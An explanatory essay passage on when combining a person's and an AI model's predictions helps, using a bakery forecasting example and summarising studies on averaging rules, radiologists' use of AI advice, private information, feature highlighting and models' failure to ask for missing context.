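To prove the theorem, Peng and colleagues show how to construct cases that defeat any rule that does not always follow the same party. For some pair of estimates, such a rule must contradict the model's prediction. Averaging does so when the person gives 90% and the model gives 40%. They then construct cases in which this pair appears only when the rule is wrong:

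| Days | Outcome | Person's estimate | Model's estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Loaves left over | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| 27 | Sold out | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| 2 | Sold out | 100% | 40% | 70% |

Both parties are calibrated here too. Averaging and the person are each wrong on three of the 32 days, and the model is wrong on two. Swapping the person's estimates with the model's gives another 32 days, on which averaging and the model are each wrong three times and the person twice. Over all 64 days, each party is wrong five times and averaging six times, so averaging is less accurate than either. The same construction works for any other rule that sometimes contradicts each party, although estimates of exactly 50% need a separate argument.

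Certainty is an exception, because if a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, nothing the other party knows can make that estimate wrong. A rule can therefore follow the person when the person is certain and the model otherwise. A broken leg comes close to this certainty. An estimate of 99% is not enough, because the cases where the other party disagrees may be exactly the 1% where the estimate is wrong.

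The theorem is about whether answers are right or wrong, not how good the probabilities are. Peng and colleagues note that, measured by squared error, averaging is never worse than the worse party. At the hill shop, averaging beats both parties, with an average squared error of 0.132 against 0.140, although it gets fewer evenings right.

The theorem also requires a guarantee for every possible set of cases, so averaging may still do well in most shops. Finally, it covers only rules that use just the two numbers. A manager has much more information than that if she knows that the street will close, that the model's data don't include the closure, and roughly how closures affect sales. The theorem is therefore no objection to the estimate of 75%.

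### What a learned rule needs

Peng and colleagues find that other methods can succeed if the parties' predictions are independent, or if it is known how those predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes. Nobody can guarantee that predictions from the manager and the model will be independent when both are based on the same bakery, so the bakery would have to learn the relationship from past results. It would need to record both estimates and the outcome for the same evenings. The manager's estimate would have to be recorded before they saw the model's, because people change their estimates when they see advice.

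Learning helps only if the person and the algorithm are each better on some kinds of case. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, assume that the pair's average error on each kind of case lies between the person's error and the algorithm's. This excludes cases like the full hotel, where the pooled estimate is outside the range of the two original estimates. Under their assumption, complementarity, in which the pair does better than either party alone, is impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every kind of case.

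Small differences may not be enough either. In their examples, two kinds of case are equally common, and the average error is 0.75 for the person and 0.50 for the algorithm. In one example, the person's errors on the two kinds are 1.15 and 0.35, and the algorithm's are 0.20 and 0.80. Giving three-quarters of the weight to whichever party is better on each kind lowers the average error to 0.45, less than either party's alone. In another, the person's errors are 1.00 and 0.50, and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65. The same weights give an average error of 0.53, which is worse than the algorithm alone.

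Learning also takes a lot of data. The hill shop's rule depends on only two disagreements, which could easily be a coincidence. To estimate how often the loaves sell out when the model gives 90% and the street is closed, with a standard error of five percentage points, the bakery needs about 75 such evenings. Only 12% of the evenings with an estimate of 90% have a closure, so it would have to wait for about 625 evenings with that estimate, and by then it might have a different model.

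Computer scientists have developed programs that learn when to leave a decision to a person, an approach called learning to defer. The program uses recorded data to estimate how likely the person is to be right, and defers if that probability is higher than the model's confidence. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the program makes the best choice only if its estimates are fine-grained enough to distinguish the cases in which the person does better. It generally can't distinguish them when the person's advantage comes from unrecorded context, because the program doesn't have that context either.

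For example, the street closes on 16% of the evenings when the model gives a 70% chance of selling out. When it closes, the chance is only 44%, so a manager who predicts leftovers is right more often than the model. But if the manager does much worse than the model on the other 84%, the program will leave both groups of evenings to the model, because its data has nothing to distinguish them.

Combining predictions avoids this problem, since the manager's prediction reflects some of the context. But Nalisnick and colleagues also prove that a prediction alone generally loses part of what the person knows. A manager who says only "it will be slow" makes the same prediction whether the street is closed for an hour or all day.

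### Outcomes that nobody sees

A rule can't be improved using outcomes that nobody observes. Unlike the bakery, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether it was right, because it can't see whether the applicant would have repaid. If the bank lends only when the loan officer and the model both approve, it never sees how disputed loans would have turned out, so it can't learn whether its cases are like the hill shop's or the harbour shop's. To find out, it would have to approve some disputed loans, ideally chosen at random, and accept the losses.

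People can also change the outcome by acting on a prediction. If the manager hears about the closure and puts up a sign at the corner to bring customers in, the loaves may sell out after all. The record would then seem to show that closures don't matter.

In other cases, people can observe outcomes, but doing so is very expensive. Byun and Wilder give the example of a scientist who can easily ask a language model to forecast the results of many experiments but can't afford to run them all. The scientist can compare the model's forecasts with their own as often as they like, but this only shows how closely the two agree, not how accurate the model's forecasts are.

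### When the person and the model make the same mistakes

Byun and Wilder asked when such a scientist can be sure of doing better with the model's forecasts than without them. Their method removes the part of the model's forecast that the scientist's own forecast already predicts, and adds a small multiple of the remainder to the scientist's forecast. Any remainder that contained information would help if the scientist knew how the model's forecasts related to the truth, but without that knowledge they can't be sure the adjustment goes in the right direction.

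Errors are correlated when the two forecasts tend to be too high or too low on the same cases. If forecasts and results follow bell curves, the method guarantees an improvement in squared error exactly when

γ < δ(1 − R²)

Here γ is the largest covariance the scientist thinks possible between their own errors and the model's, and δ is the smallest they think possible between the model's forecasts and the truth. A covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together. The scientist's own forecasts account for a share R² of the variation in results.

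If the scientist accounts for half of the variation, γ has to be less than half of δ, and if they account for 90%, γ has to be less than a tenth of δ. The more variation the scientist already accounts for, the less shared error they can tolerate. If the errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the scientist only needs to be sure that the model's forecasts have some minimum positive connection with the truth.

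Byun and Wilder compared the errors in human forecasts with those in forecasts by GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025. The two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, and 0.22 on 43 survey experiments in social science. Asking the model to reason as a contrarian lowered these figures to 0.50 and −0.34, but most other instructions made little difference.

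Even the contrarian forecasts hardly helped on ForecastBench. Correcting the human forecasts' calibration by rescaling them to fit the outcomes reduced their squared error from 0.514 to 0.154, and adding the model's forecasts reduced it only to 0.153.

The figure of 0.96 probably overstates how far people and the model share blind spots. Suppose a person gives an event a 60% chance and a model gives it 70%. If the event happens, both estimates were too low, and if it doesn't, both were too high. On yes-or-no questions, the randomness of the outcome therefore makes their errors correlated, even when they use different evidence.

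A stricter limit applies when a rule can use only each party's answer and confidence. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue that no such rule can beat the better party once the correlation between the two parties' errors passes a certain threshold. When the parties mostly fail on the same cases, the few disagreements tend to arise where neither has strong evidence, so their confidence is a poor guide to which of them is right.

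When two parties are equally accurate and right only slightly more than half the time, the threshold is roughly equal to their accuracy, so it is about 0.55 if both are right 55% of the time. The formula is not exact for more accurate parties, and Guo and colleagues explain those cases inconsistently. They put the threshold at 0.8 when both parties are right 80% of the time, but also write that the errors of near-perfect parties must be almost uncorrelated. The formula is therefore a poor guide for a bakery whose model is usually right.

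Guo and colleagues exclude discussions in which the parties arrive at an answer that neither had before, so their limit doesn't apply if the manager tells the model about the street closure and the model produces a new estimate that accounts for it.

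## What people with private information do with AI advice

An override can make a forecast worse for two reasons. The person may know nothing useful that the model lacks, in which case they should have left the forecast alone. Or they may know something useful but use it badly, for example by adjusting for a fact the forecast already included. A bakery that can't tell which happened may take the decision away from a manager who only needed better instructions.

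A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together do worse on average than the better of the two alone (cited in Guo and Spiess, *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, 2026). The same team's 2026 analysis of generative AI found the same pattern in a much larger set of results. Neither average shows whether the people had anything to contribute. To find that out, researchers have to know what information each party has, and several experiments now control this.

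### The same weight every time

Experimenters usually call a person's unrecorded context "private information". In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked people online to predict demand for 20 products while looking at an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using about the same weight each time. They should have stayed close to the algorithm's prediction when they had no private information and moved away from it when they had some. The researchers call this behavior naive advice weighting and found that it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

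An example from the bakery shows why a constant weight goes wrong in both directions. Suppose the model forecasts demand for 100 loaves, which is the best estimate from the recorded facts. The manager, who forecasts less well, would guess 80. A street closure lowers demand by 40. (The figures are invented.) If the manager gives both estimates equal weight, this is what happens:

| Evening | Model | Manager | Average | Best estimate |
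|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 100 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Street closed | 100 | 40 | 70 | 60 |

The average is ten loaves too low on the ordinary evening and ten too high on the evening of the closure. Write M for the model's forecast, P for the manager's guess without the news, z for the effect of the news and w for the weight on the model. The error is then

average − best estimate = (1 − w)(P − M) − wz

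The first term comes from the manager's weaker guess about ordinary demand. The second is the part of the news that averaging discards. Putting more weight w on the model shrinks the first term and increases the second. With 90% of the weight on the model, the forecast is only two loaves too low on an ordinary evening, but 34 too high when the street closes. Telling people to trust the algorithm more therefore helps on most evenings, but does the most harm when they know something the model doesn't.

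Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two remedies. In their second experiment, they told participants which variables the algorithm used but not how it used them, which reduced prediction error by 25%. The manager can use such a list to check whether the model already takes the closure into account. Without one, it is hard to know which facts belong in z, and a constant weight may just be a way of hedging.

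In the third experiment, the researchers tried to get participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of their private information. Error fell by 34%. In the bakery example, the manager no longer needs P. She keeps the forecast of 100 on ordinary evenings and subtracts 40 when the street closes, so both terms of the error disappear. If she overestimates the effect of a closure and subtracts 60, her forecast will be 20 too low, but only on evenings with a closure. The two percentages come from separate experiments, so their difference is only a rough guide to how much the second remedy adds to the first.

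### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

In a hospital, it is less obvious what the person knows that the AI does not. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured the value of the two kinds of information separately. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. For each patient, the radiologists saw one of four combinations:

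| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without history | X-ray | X-ray and AI prediction |
| With history | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and AI prediction |

The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It can resolve ambiguities in an image. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood, and pus after pneumonia is more likely if the patient has a persistent cough. The AI system, CheXpert, had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used no other information. The histories existed in writing, but privacy rules and the work of reviewing the text by hand make them hard to use for training.

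Most radiologists saw each patient only once. A group of 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. Another 35 read 50 patients first without the AI prediction and then with it. This let the researchers compare the same radiologist's assessments of the same patient with and without the AI.

The researchers scored the answers against the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists, since many chest conditions have no definitive test. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with the specialists. The specialists had also read the histories, which may have favoured radiologists who did the same.

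Seeing a patient's history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' verdicts. The AI's predictions made no significant difference on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The predictions did influence the radiologists. When they could see them, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, and they spent about 4% longer on each patient.

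So these radiologists had useful context and the AI had useful evidence, but the radiologists combined the two poorly. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's own probability with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. A perfect reasoner would have given an uncertain prediction little weight.

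### The two updating errors

To find out what the radiologists were doing, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a rule for how they revised their odds:

log of final odds = 0.88 × log of own odds + 0.26 × log of the AI's likelihood ratio

A perfect reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both their own evidence and the AI's. The radiologists gave their own evidence close to that weight, but gave the AI's about a quarter of the weight it would get at face value. The researchers call this automation neglect.

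The second error is in the likelihood ratio. A radiologist and an AI looking at the same X-ray will often notice the same things, so the radiologist should consider only what the AI's prediction adds to what they have already seen. In the best-fitting rule, radiologists instead treated the prediction as independent evidence, an error the researchers call signal dependence neglect.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the probability at 50%. The AI gives 30%. Compared with the usual 10%, that looks like evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. But the AI has examined the same shadow, and suppose it usually gives much more than 30% when such a shadow is a sign of disease. The AI's 30% should then make the radiologist *less* confident. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence moves the wrong way.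 At full weight, the probability would rise to 79%, and at the weights the researchers estimated it rises to 59%. (The weights are real and the patient is invented.)

Automation neglect alone can't produce this mistake. Someone who only gives the AI too little weight moves in the right direction and stops too soon, so the advice still does some good. Signal dependence neglect can send them the wrong way. The researchers sorted the radiologists' assessments by what would happen if they treated the AI's evidence as independent, and then compared the actual results with and without AI:

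| Treating the AI's evidence as independent would move the radiologist | Share of assessments | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| In the right direction, but too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| In the wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

The average error was about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so these changes are substantial. They almost cancel each other out, so the AI seemed to make no difference overall.

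The two errors partly offset each other. In the example, giving the AI too little weight means the estimate rises only to 59% instead of 79%. A hospital that only taught its radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make some of their diagnoses worse. The radiologists would also have to learn when the AI's advice repeats what they have already seen.

Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from mistaken beliefs about the AI. Fear of liability, another explanation they considered, does not seem to have made the radiologists unwilling to rule anything out, because the radiologists lowered their estimates, on average, when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

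The radiologists had already received something like the first remedy from the demand experiments. They knew that the AI used only the X-ray, and they had to correctly answer questions about their instructions before starting. A list of inputs probably helps a bakery manager more than a radiologist, because the manager can check whether "street closures" is on it. "X-ray" covers everything visible in the image, so a radiologist can't tell from the word which shadows the AI noticed.

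The errors also varied from person to person. Access to the AI improved average performance for 48% of the radiologists. According to later research that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicts who gains. Radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gain more.

### Too much faith in one's own evidence

People also discount evidence from other people. In *Not Learning from Others* (2026), Conlon, Mani and colleagues describe experiments in which people drew balls from an urn and could also learn what a partner had drawn. In one experiment, with 292 adults, participants gave their partner's draws 41% less weight than their own. They discounted the partner's draws even when they sat beside the partner and saw the balls as clearly as their own, so they had no reason to suspect lying. Distrust of machines is therefore not the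 only possible reason the manager might give the model too little weight.

People can give advice too little weight relative to their own evidence either by undervaluing the advice or by overvaluing the evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) separated these errors in an online fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants judged whether statements were true, using a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a link to a Google search. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had copied its answer. Unlike the radiologists, they gave the AI's predictions about the right weight, but they were too sure of what they had found or remembered themselves. At least 7.7% of their wrong answers came from combining the evidence badly.

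The remedy depends on which mistake people make. Evidence of the model's accuracy should help people who undervalue it, while people who overrate their own judgement need to see their own record. A hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, described in *Management Science*'s *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, supports the second remedy. When managers received feedback on how well they had chosen workers, the share who delegated the choice to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50%. A bakery could give its manager similar feedback by showing how past overrides turned out.

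The fact-checkers also show what happens when people have little private information. Much of what they knew, or could find with a search, was available to a better model too. The researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best possible division of work between people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

Paying people for performance does not seem to correct these errors. The radiology researchers offered a random subset of participants a $120 bonus, which they were more likely to win if their probabilities were more accurate. The offer had no significant effect on the results. In another experiment from the special issue, Greiner and colleagues found that paying people for performance when they estimated Airbnb prices increased both their effort and their reliance on an algorithm's advice. A personal stake, the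 feature that makes a mechanism price-like in the strong sense, may thus make the manager more willing to check the street and to consider the model's advice, but she still wouldn't know how much of her own information that advice already reflects.

### Overrides in shops, courts and banks

The field evidence is harder to interpret because researchers often can't see what the person knew. Studies of retail planners come closest to a clean test. In Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl's grocery research, overrides helped more often when planners knew something the system could not know. Planners who adjusted for weather or discounts also had context, but it was not private.

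The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a large field experiment in which Kesavan and colleagues (2025) let people adjust the forecasts that went into the inventory algorithm of an American chain of car-parts shops. Profits rose by 4.92% on average. The adjustments helped most with products that had high margins, came from large suppliers or had little sales history. One would expect local knowledge to matter most for the last group, because an algorithm has little data on a new part, while an employee may know which cars it fits and how many of them are on the local roads.

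The same experiment shows why forecast error alone is not enough to judge an override. If running out of a profitable part costs much more than storing a spare one, an adjustment that makes the forecast less accurate can still make money.

Guo and Spiess cite a 2023 paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that many judges do worse when they override an algorithm's recommendation. Judges usually have information that the algorithm lacks, such as the defendant's face and manner in court. But if that information predicts little about what the defendant will do after release, a judge who relies on it will override often and gain nothing. The remedies for naive advice weighting would not help such a judge, because they recommend adjusting only for private information, and the judge would still have to know whether that information predicts anything.

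Lenders can gain from overriding an algorithm even when their evaluators have no private information about the applicant. In a field experiment, Wang and colleagues had loan evaluators work with an algorithm under four arrangements, which differed in how much information the decision required and in whether the algorithm disclosed its reasons. In all four, the evaluators and the algorithm did better together than either did alone. The gain grew when evaluators looked for inconsistencies in the algorithm's recommendations, which takes no special knowledge of the applicant, and overrode it because of them.

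This is complementarity in a working business, which the average result of the 2024 meta-analysis might suggest is unlikely. In the field results, people do better when they override the algorithm to correct something they can identify, such as a missing fact or an inconsistency, than when they replace its general judgement with their own.

### College advisers

A college adviser, unlike a forecaster, tries to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University whose software flagged students at risk of falling behind. The university had been one of eleven institutions in a randomised trial. Of its 1,037 students in the trial, 520 got intensive advice from specially trained staff who used the software, and the rest got the usual advice. After four years, students in the first group had earned six more credits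 on average, and their grade averages were 0.16 points higher. Their graduation rate after six years was 7% higher. None of the other ten institutions saw a significant benefit.

The trial tested the software and the advisers together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Schechtman and colleagues looked for signs that the advisers had used information the software did not have. The advisers had logged 5,269 meetings and which of 20 actions they took, such as correcting a student's timetable or suggesting career counselling.

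The test compares students who look the same in the administrative data. If the students whom advisers send to career counselling, for example, later do systematically better or worse than those they don't send, the advisers' choices were related to something the data don't contain. Five kinds of action passed this test, and they made up about two-thirds of all the actions the advisers took.

Passing the test does not prove that the advisers chose well. If counselling helped every student equally and an adviser assigned it by coin toss, the counselled students would also do better. Schechtman and colleagues prove that no amount of observational data can rule out such explanations. Ruling them out would require an experiment that assigned actions at random for some students and let the advisers choose for others.

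The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances, few of which a transcript would show, so it is more plausible that the advisers used what they knew. They usually learned these things by asking. The software's alert was useful partly because it identified whom to ask, much as a price can prompt people to look for information that nobody has yet collected.

### What the model should show

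The model doesn't have the manager's private information, so it can't determine which of its facts she needs. It could give her a recommendation alone, a probability, or some of the supporting evidence.

In the fact-checking experiment, people who made the final decision did best when they saw the AI's exact probability. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this did too little harm to justify hiding the number. Showing only three levels, like a traffic light, worked about equally well. It might work less well for the bakery manager, who has to tell 70% from 90% when the street is closed. The fact-checkers may seldom have had evidence strong enough for such differences to matter.

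Even an exact probability doesn't show which facts the model took into account. Guo and Spiess propose feature highlighting, in which an algorithm picks out a few facts about each case and leaves the person to judge them. The algorithm has access to every recorded feature of a case but may show at most *k* of them, because people can take in only so much. It can show different features for different cases.

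A small example shows why this flexibility is valuable. Suppose the bakery's records contain ten yes-or-no facts about tomorrow, each of which is unusual on one day in ten, independently of the others. The manager assumes that anything she isn't shown is normal. If the screen always shows the same two facts, she will miss an average of 0.8 unusual facts a day. If it instead shows up to two facts that are unusual tomorrow, she will miss an average of only 0.08, because more than two are seldom unusual on the same day.

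Guo and Spiess tested the idea in a simulation based on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. When the algorithm chose up to ten facts to show for each home, the simulated person's loss was less than half of what it was with a fixed selection. Showing these facts also worked better than showing all 43. People can draw the wrong conclusions from extra information, so a good algorithm sometimes leaves out a fact that would mislead more than it helped.

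Which facts the algorithm should show depends on how people interpret its selection. A "sophisticated" person, in Guo and Spiess's terms, also learns from what the algorithm leaves out. If the screen normally shows anything unusual and shows nothing about the buses, a sophisticated manager concludes that they are running normally. A "naive" manager takes the facts at face value and relies on her usual expectations for everything else.

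A designer who assumes people are sophisticated can use the choice of fact as a code. For example, showing the weather might mean "expect a busy day", whatever the weather is. A manager who didn't know the code would learn only the weather. Guo and Spiess prove that a selection designed for sophisticated people can work arbitrarily badly for naive ones. Finding the best selection for sophisticated people can also take an impractical amount of computing. They recommend designing for naive people, since sophisticated people do at least as well with the same facts.

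Highlighting also lets the manager check each fact against the records, whereas a summary written by a language model may contain mistakes. She still has to trust whoever decided what to highlight, because a flour wholesaler who wanted to sell more flour could mislead her by highlighting only the good news.

The simulated people in the housing exercise had no private information, and Guo and Spiess treat such information only as an extension of their main model. They also want highlighted facts to replace a prediction, which would leave the manager to weigh the facts in her head. Older research on expert judgement suggests that people do this less well than a formula, so it seems better to show her the highlights alongside the probability so that she can check what the probability already includes.

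Highlights alone would not be enough for that check, because if the screen doesn't mention the street, the city's records may show nothing unusual there, or the model may have no data about streets. With a fixed list of the model's inputs, like the one Balakrishnan and colleagues gave their participants, the manager could tell which is true. If the list includes the city's closure notices but the screen shows none for tomorrow, she should ask whether the notice has reached the system. If nothing on the list relates to closures, she can adjust the 90% for the full effect of the news.

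## Getting the person's context into the model

If the model's inputs don't include street closures, the manager can type that the street will be closed all day tomorrow and ask for a new estimate. If the model uses this information well, it will lower its estimate from 90% to 75%, and she won't need to adjust for the closure herself. How much of the problem this solves depends on what kind of context she has.

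### Five kinds of unrecorded context

Nobody has written down the closure. The manager can type it in, or the bakery can connect the model to the city's notices.

People also leave out facts because they don't realise the facts matter. Suppose the manager knows that the owner of the café next door is away at a wedding. She doesn't connect this with bread, although the café buys 20 loaves every morning. She would answer at once if the model asked whether any regular customer was away, but she is unlikely to mention it unprompted.

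Skills and impressions are harder to pass on. A baker's feel for dough is what Polanyi called tacit knowledge, and the manager's sense that tomorrow will be slow may be too. Asking people to explain such knowledge won't produce much, but a camera may capture some of the cues, or the person can enter the judgement itself as a number.

The person's aims are context too. On cost and sales alone, the extra batch is worth baking above a 60% chance. Suppose the bakery is courting a new hotel, and would give up another $50 to avoid running out of bread. The batch is then worth $150 instead of $100 on a day when the loaves would sell out, and the threshold falls to 40%. At a 44% chance, the batch is a mistake without the hotel and sensible with it. (The bakery's figures in this section are invented.)

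Some facts don't exist until someone acts. Neither the bakery's manager nor its customers know whether customers would walk round the barrier if the bakery put up a sign at the corner. Hayek thought only competition could discover this kind of knowledge.

| Kind of context | Telling the model | Questions from the model | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact nobody has written down | Works | Remind the person | Works, if someone connects the source |
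| Fact the person doesn't know is relevant | Seldom happens | Work, if they are the right questions | Works, if someone foresaw the need |
| Skill or impression | Works only as a rating or an amount | Can ask for the rating | Captures some of the cues |
| The person's aims | Works, once the person knows them | Help, by making the person choose | Past choices give hints |
| Fact that arises only once someone acts | Can't work yet | Can't work yet | Works after a trial |

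### What people leave out

People leave out even plain facts when they describe a situation to a model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache on a night at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The participants played the patient. Some consulted one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

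When the researchers gave the models the whole scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases. About a quarter of the cases went wrong before the model had named a relevant condition. At least another third went wrong between the model's reply and the participant's answer, so getting context into the model would have solved the smaller part of the problem.

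The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the information the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never added anything. One participant seems to have deliberately held back information to test the model with it later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions in the participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, so people were little better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

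Everything the participants needed to tell the model was written down in front of them, so none of it was tacit. They still left out facts, probably because they didn't know which ones mattered. Small differences in wording also affected the model's advice. When two people sent very similar descriptions of the symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care.

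The trial took place in 2024, and newer models give better medical advice, at least when they receive a full description. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five newer models judged how urgently patients needed care, scoring 63.6% in a constrained format and 70.1% in a natural one. One of the constrained formats requires the model to choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. These tests don't show whether patients now supply the facts that a model needs.

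Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues had a model play the patient, the simulated patient identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Simulated patients also did well in different scenarios than real people. Most research on how models handle conversation also simulates the user, so we can probably learn more from it about the models than about the people who consult them.

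### Facts that arrive one at a time

The manager might ask for a forecast, then mention the closure, and a minute later remember the café's order. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models do when they get information in pieces like this. They took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message. The 15 models they tested did 39% worse on average than when they got the whole instruction at once. When the models got all the pieces as a list in a single message, they reached 95% of their scores with the whole instructions, so the splitting had lost little information.

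The models often attempted a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on that answer when new facts arrived. A model advising a bakery might assume in its first reply that the street is open, and never fully drop the assumption. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, so a fact in the middle of a conversation had less effect.

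The models' best attempts got only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. The manager could therefore type the same facts on two evenings and get a good forecast only once. Restating everything in a final message recovered part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 with complete instructions, 59 when they came in pieces, and 77 after a restatement.

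Newer models lose less accuracy. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026) reports a follow-up by Laban's team in which the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. When a conversation goes wrong, the researchers recommend asking the model to summarise all the requests so far and starting a new conversation from the summary.

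*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) found a smaller loss in a different task. Ten models answered questions using documents that a search system found, and did 11.7% worse when they received the question in pieces. One of them, Google's Gemma-4-31B, lost almost nothing on average, although its answers varied more from one attempt to the next.

Handa and Azad also traced part of the loss to the search. Rewording a question changed which documents the system found, even when the meaning stayed the same. If the manager types "they're digging up the road", a search for those words may miss a city notice headed "temporary traffic order". But even when the search found every document needed, the models scored lower if the question came in pieces.

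Evidence from real patients' questions is consistent with this but harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on follow-up questions, but the follow-ups may have been harder.

Until models handle conversation better, the manager should put everything she knows into one message.

### Questions from the model

The manager won't think to mention the wedding unless a question from the model prompts it. Questions take time, and an answer is useful only if it could change the decision.

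When the model gives 90%, it has no reason to ask about the street before recommending the extra batch, which pays whether the street is open or closed. When the model gives 70%, a closure makes the batch a mistake that loses $16.25 on average. The street closes on 16% of such evenings, so the answer is worth

16% × $16.25 = $2.60 an evening

Asking about the street takes seconds and is probably worth it. Asking about everything that might matter could easily cost more than it saves.

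Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested whether models request enough information. They gave models problems with some facts missing and let them request facts one at a time before answering. The researchers knew which facts would settle each problem, so they could judge the questions separately from the answer. Suppose the bakery should bake extra only if the street is open and the café still wants its loaves. A model that is told only that the street is open and then recommends baking extra has stopped too soon, even if the café does still want its loaves and the advice is right.

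The models answered "none" in only 0.6% of cases when asked how many more facts they needed to solve logic problems with missing facts. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model identified the right pair in more than 40% of cases. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only a little. They solved the same problems when they received all the missing facts, so their failures came from not asking for the right facts rather than from poor reasoning.

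A bad first question did little harm if the model went on to ask a relevant one. In medical problems the order mattered too, because an early finding determines which examination makes sense next. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are no longer the newest. The test also didn't penalize models for asking questions, whereas in a bakery at closing time, answering them takes time the staff may not have.

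In ordinary use, nobody asks the model how much context it is missing, and it often doesn't mention it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studied research agents, which search for sources and write reports on a user's question. When a request lacked key information, the agents most often went ahead without any sign of having noticed. If they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on, which didn't reliably improve the answer and could make it worse. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise an ambiguous question when tested on it, but rarely asked for clarification when they simply had to respond to it.

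More context can even lead a model to ask fewer questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, models given retrieved documents were less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous. *The Severance Problem* (2026) reports that assistants with a memory of the user identified fewer of the personal facts they lacked than assistants without one. With memory, the rate of hallucination (made-up content) rose from 1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%. A manager who tells the model about the closure might therefore be asked for less of the other information it needs.

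*The Severance Problem* proposes giving the assistant an explicit list of the kinds of things it may not know. For the bakery, the forecast screen could show a short list of categories such as the street, staff absences, regular customers and special orders. The model then doesn't have to work out what is missing, and seeing "regular customers" might remind the manager of the wedding. But a fixed list can't cover anything nobody thought to include.

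A missing aim can be harder to notice than a missing fact. *AM-Bench* (2026) removed or blurred parts of the instructions for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. When the goal was unclear or missing, their completion rate fell by 57 percentage points, and some agents stopped to ask for what they needed. Without clear background information, they processed much more text but succeeded no more often, perhaps because they searched for the right data themselves. When a constraint was missing altogether, they completed about as many tasks as with full instructions, but every completed run violated the constraint. If the manager never says that the bakers can't start before four, the model may produce a finished baking plan that starts them at three, with no sign that a constraint was missing.

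### Asking for an adjustment instead of a forecast

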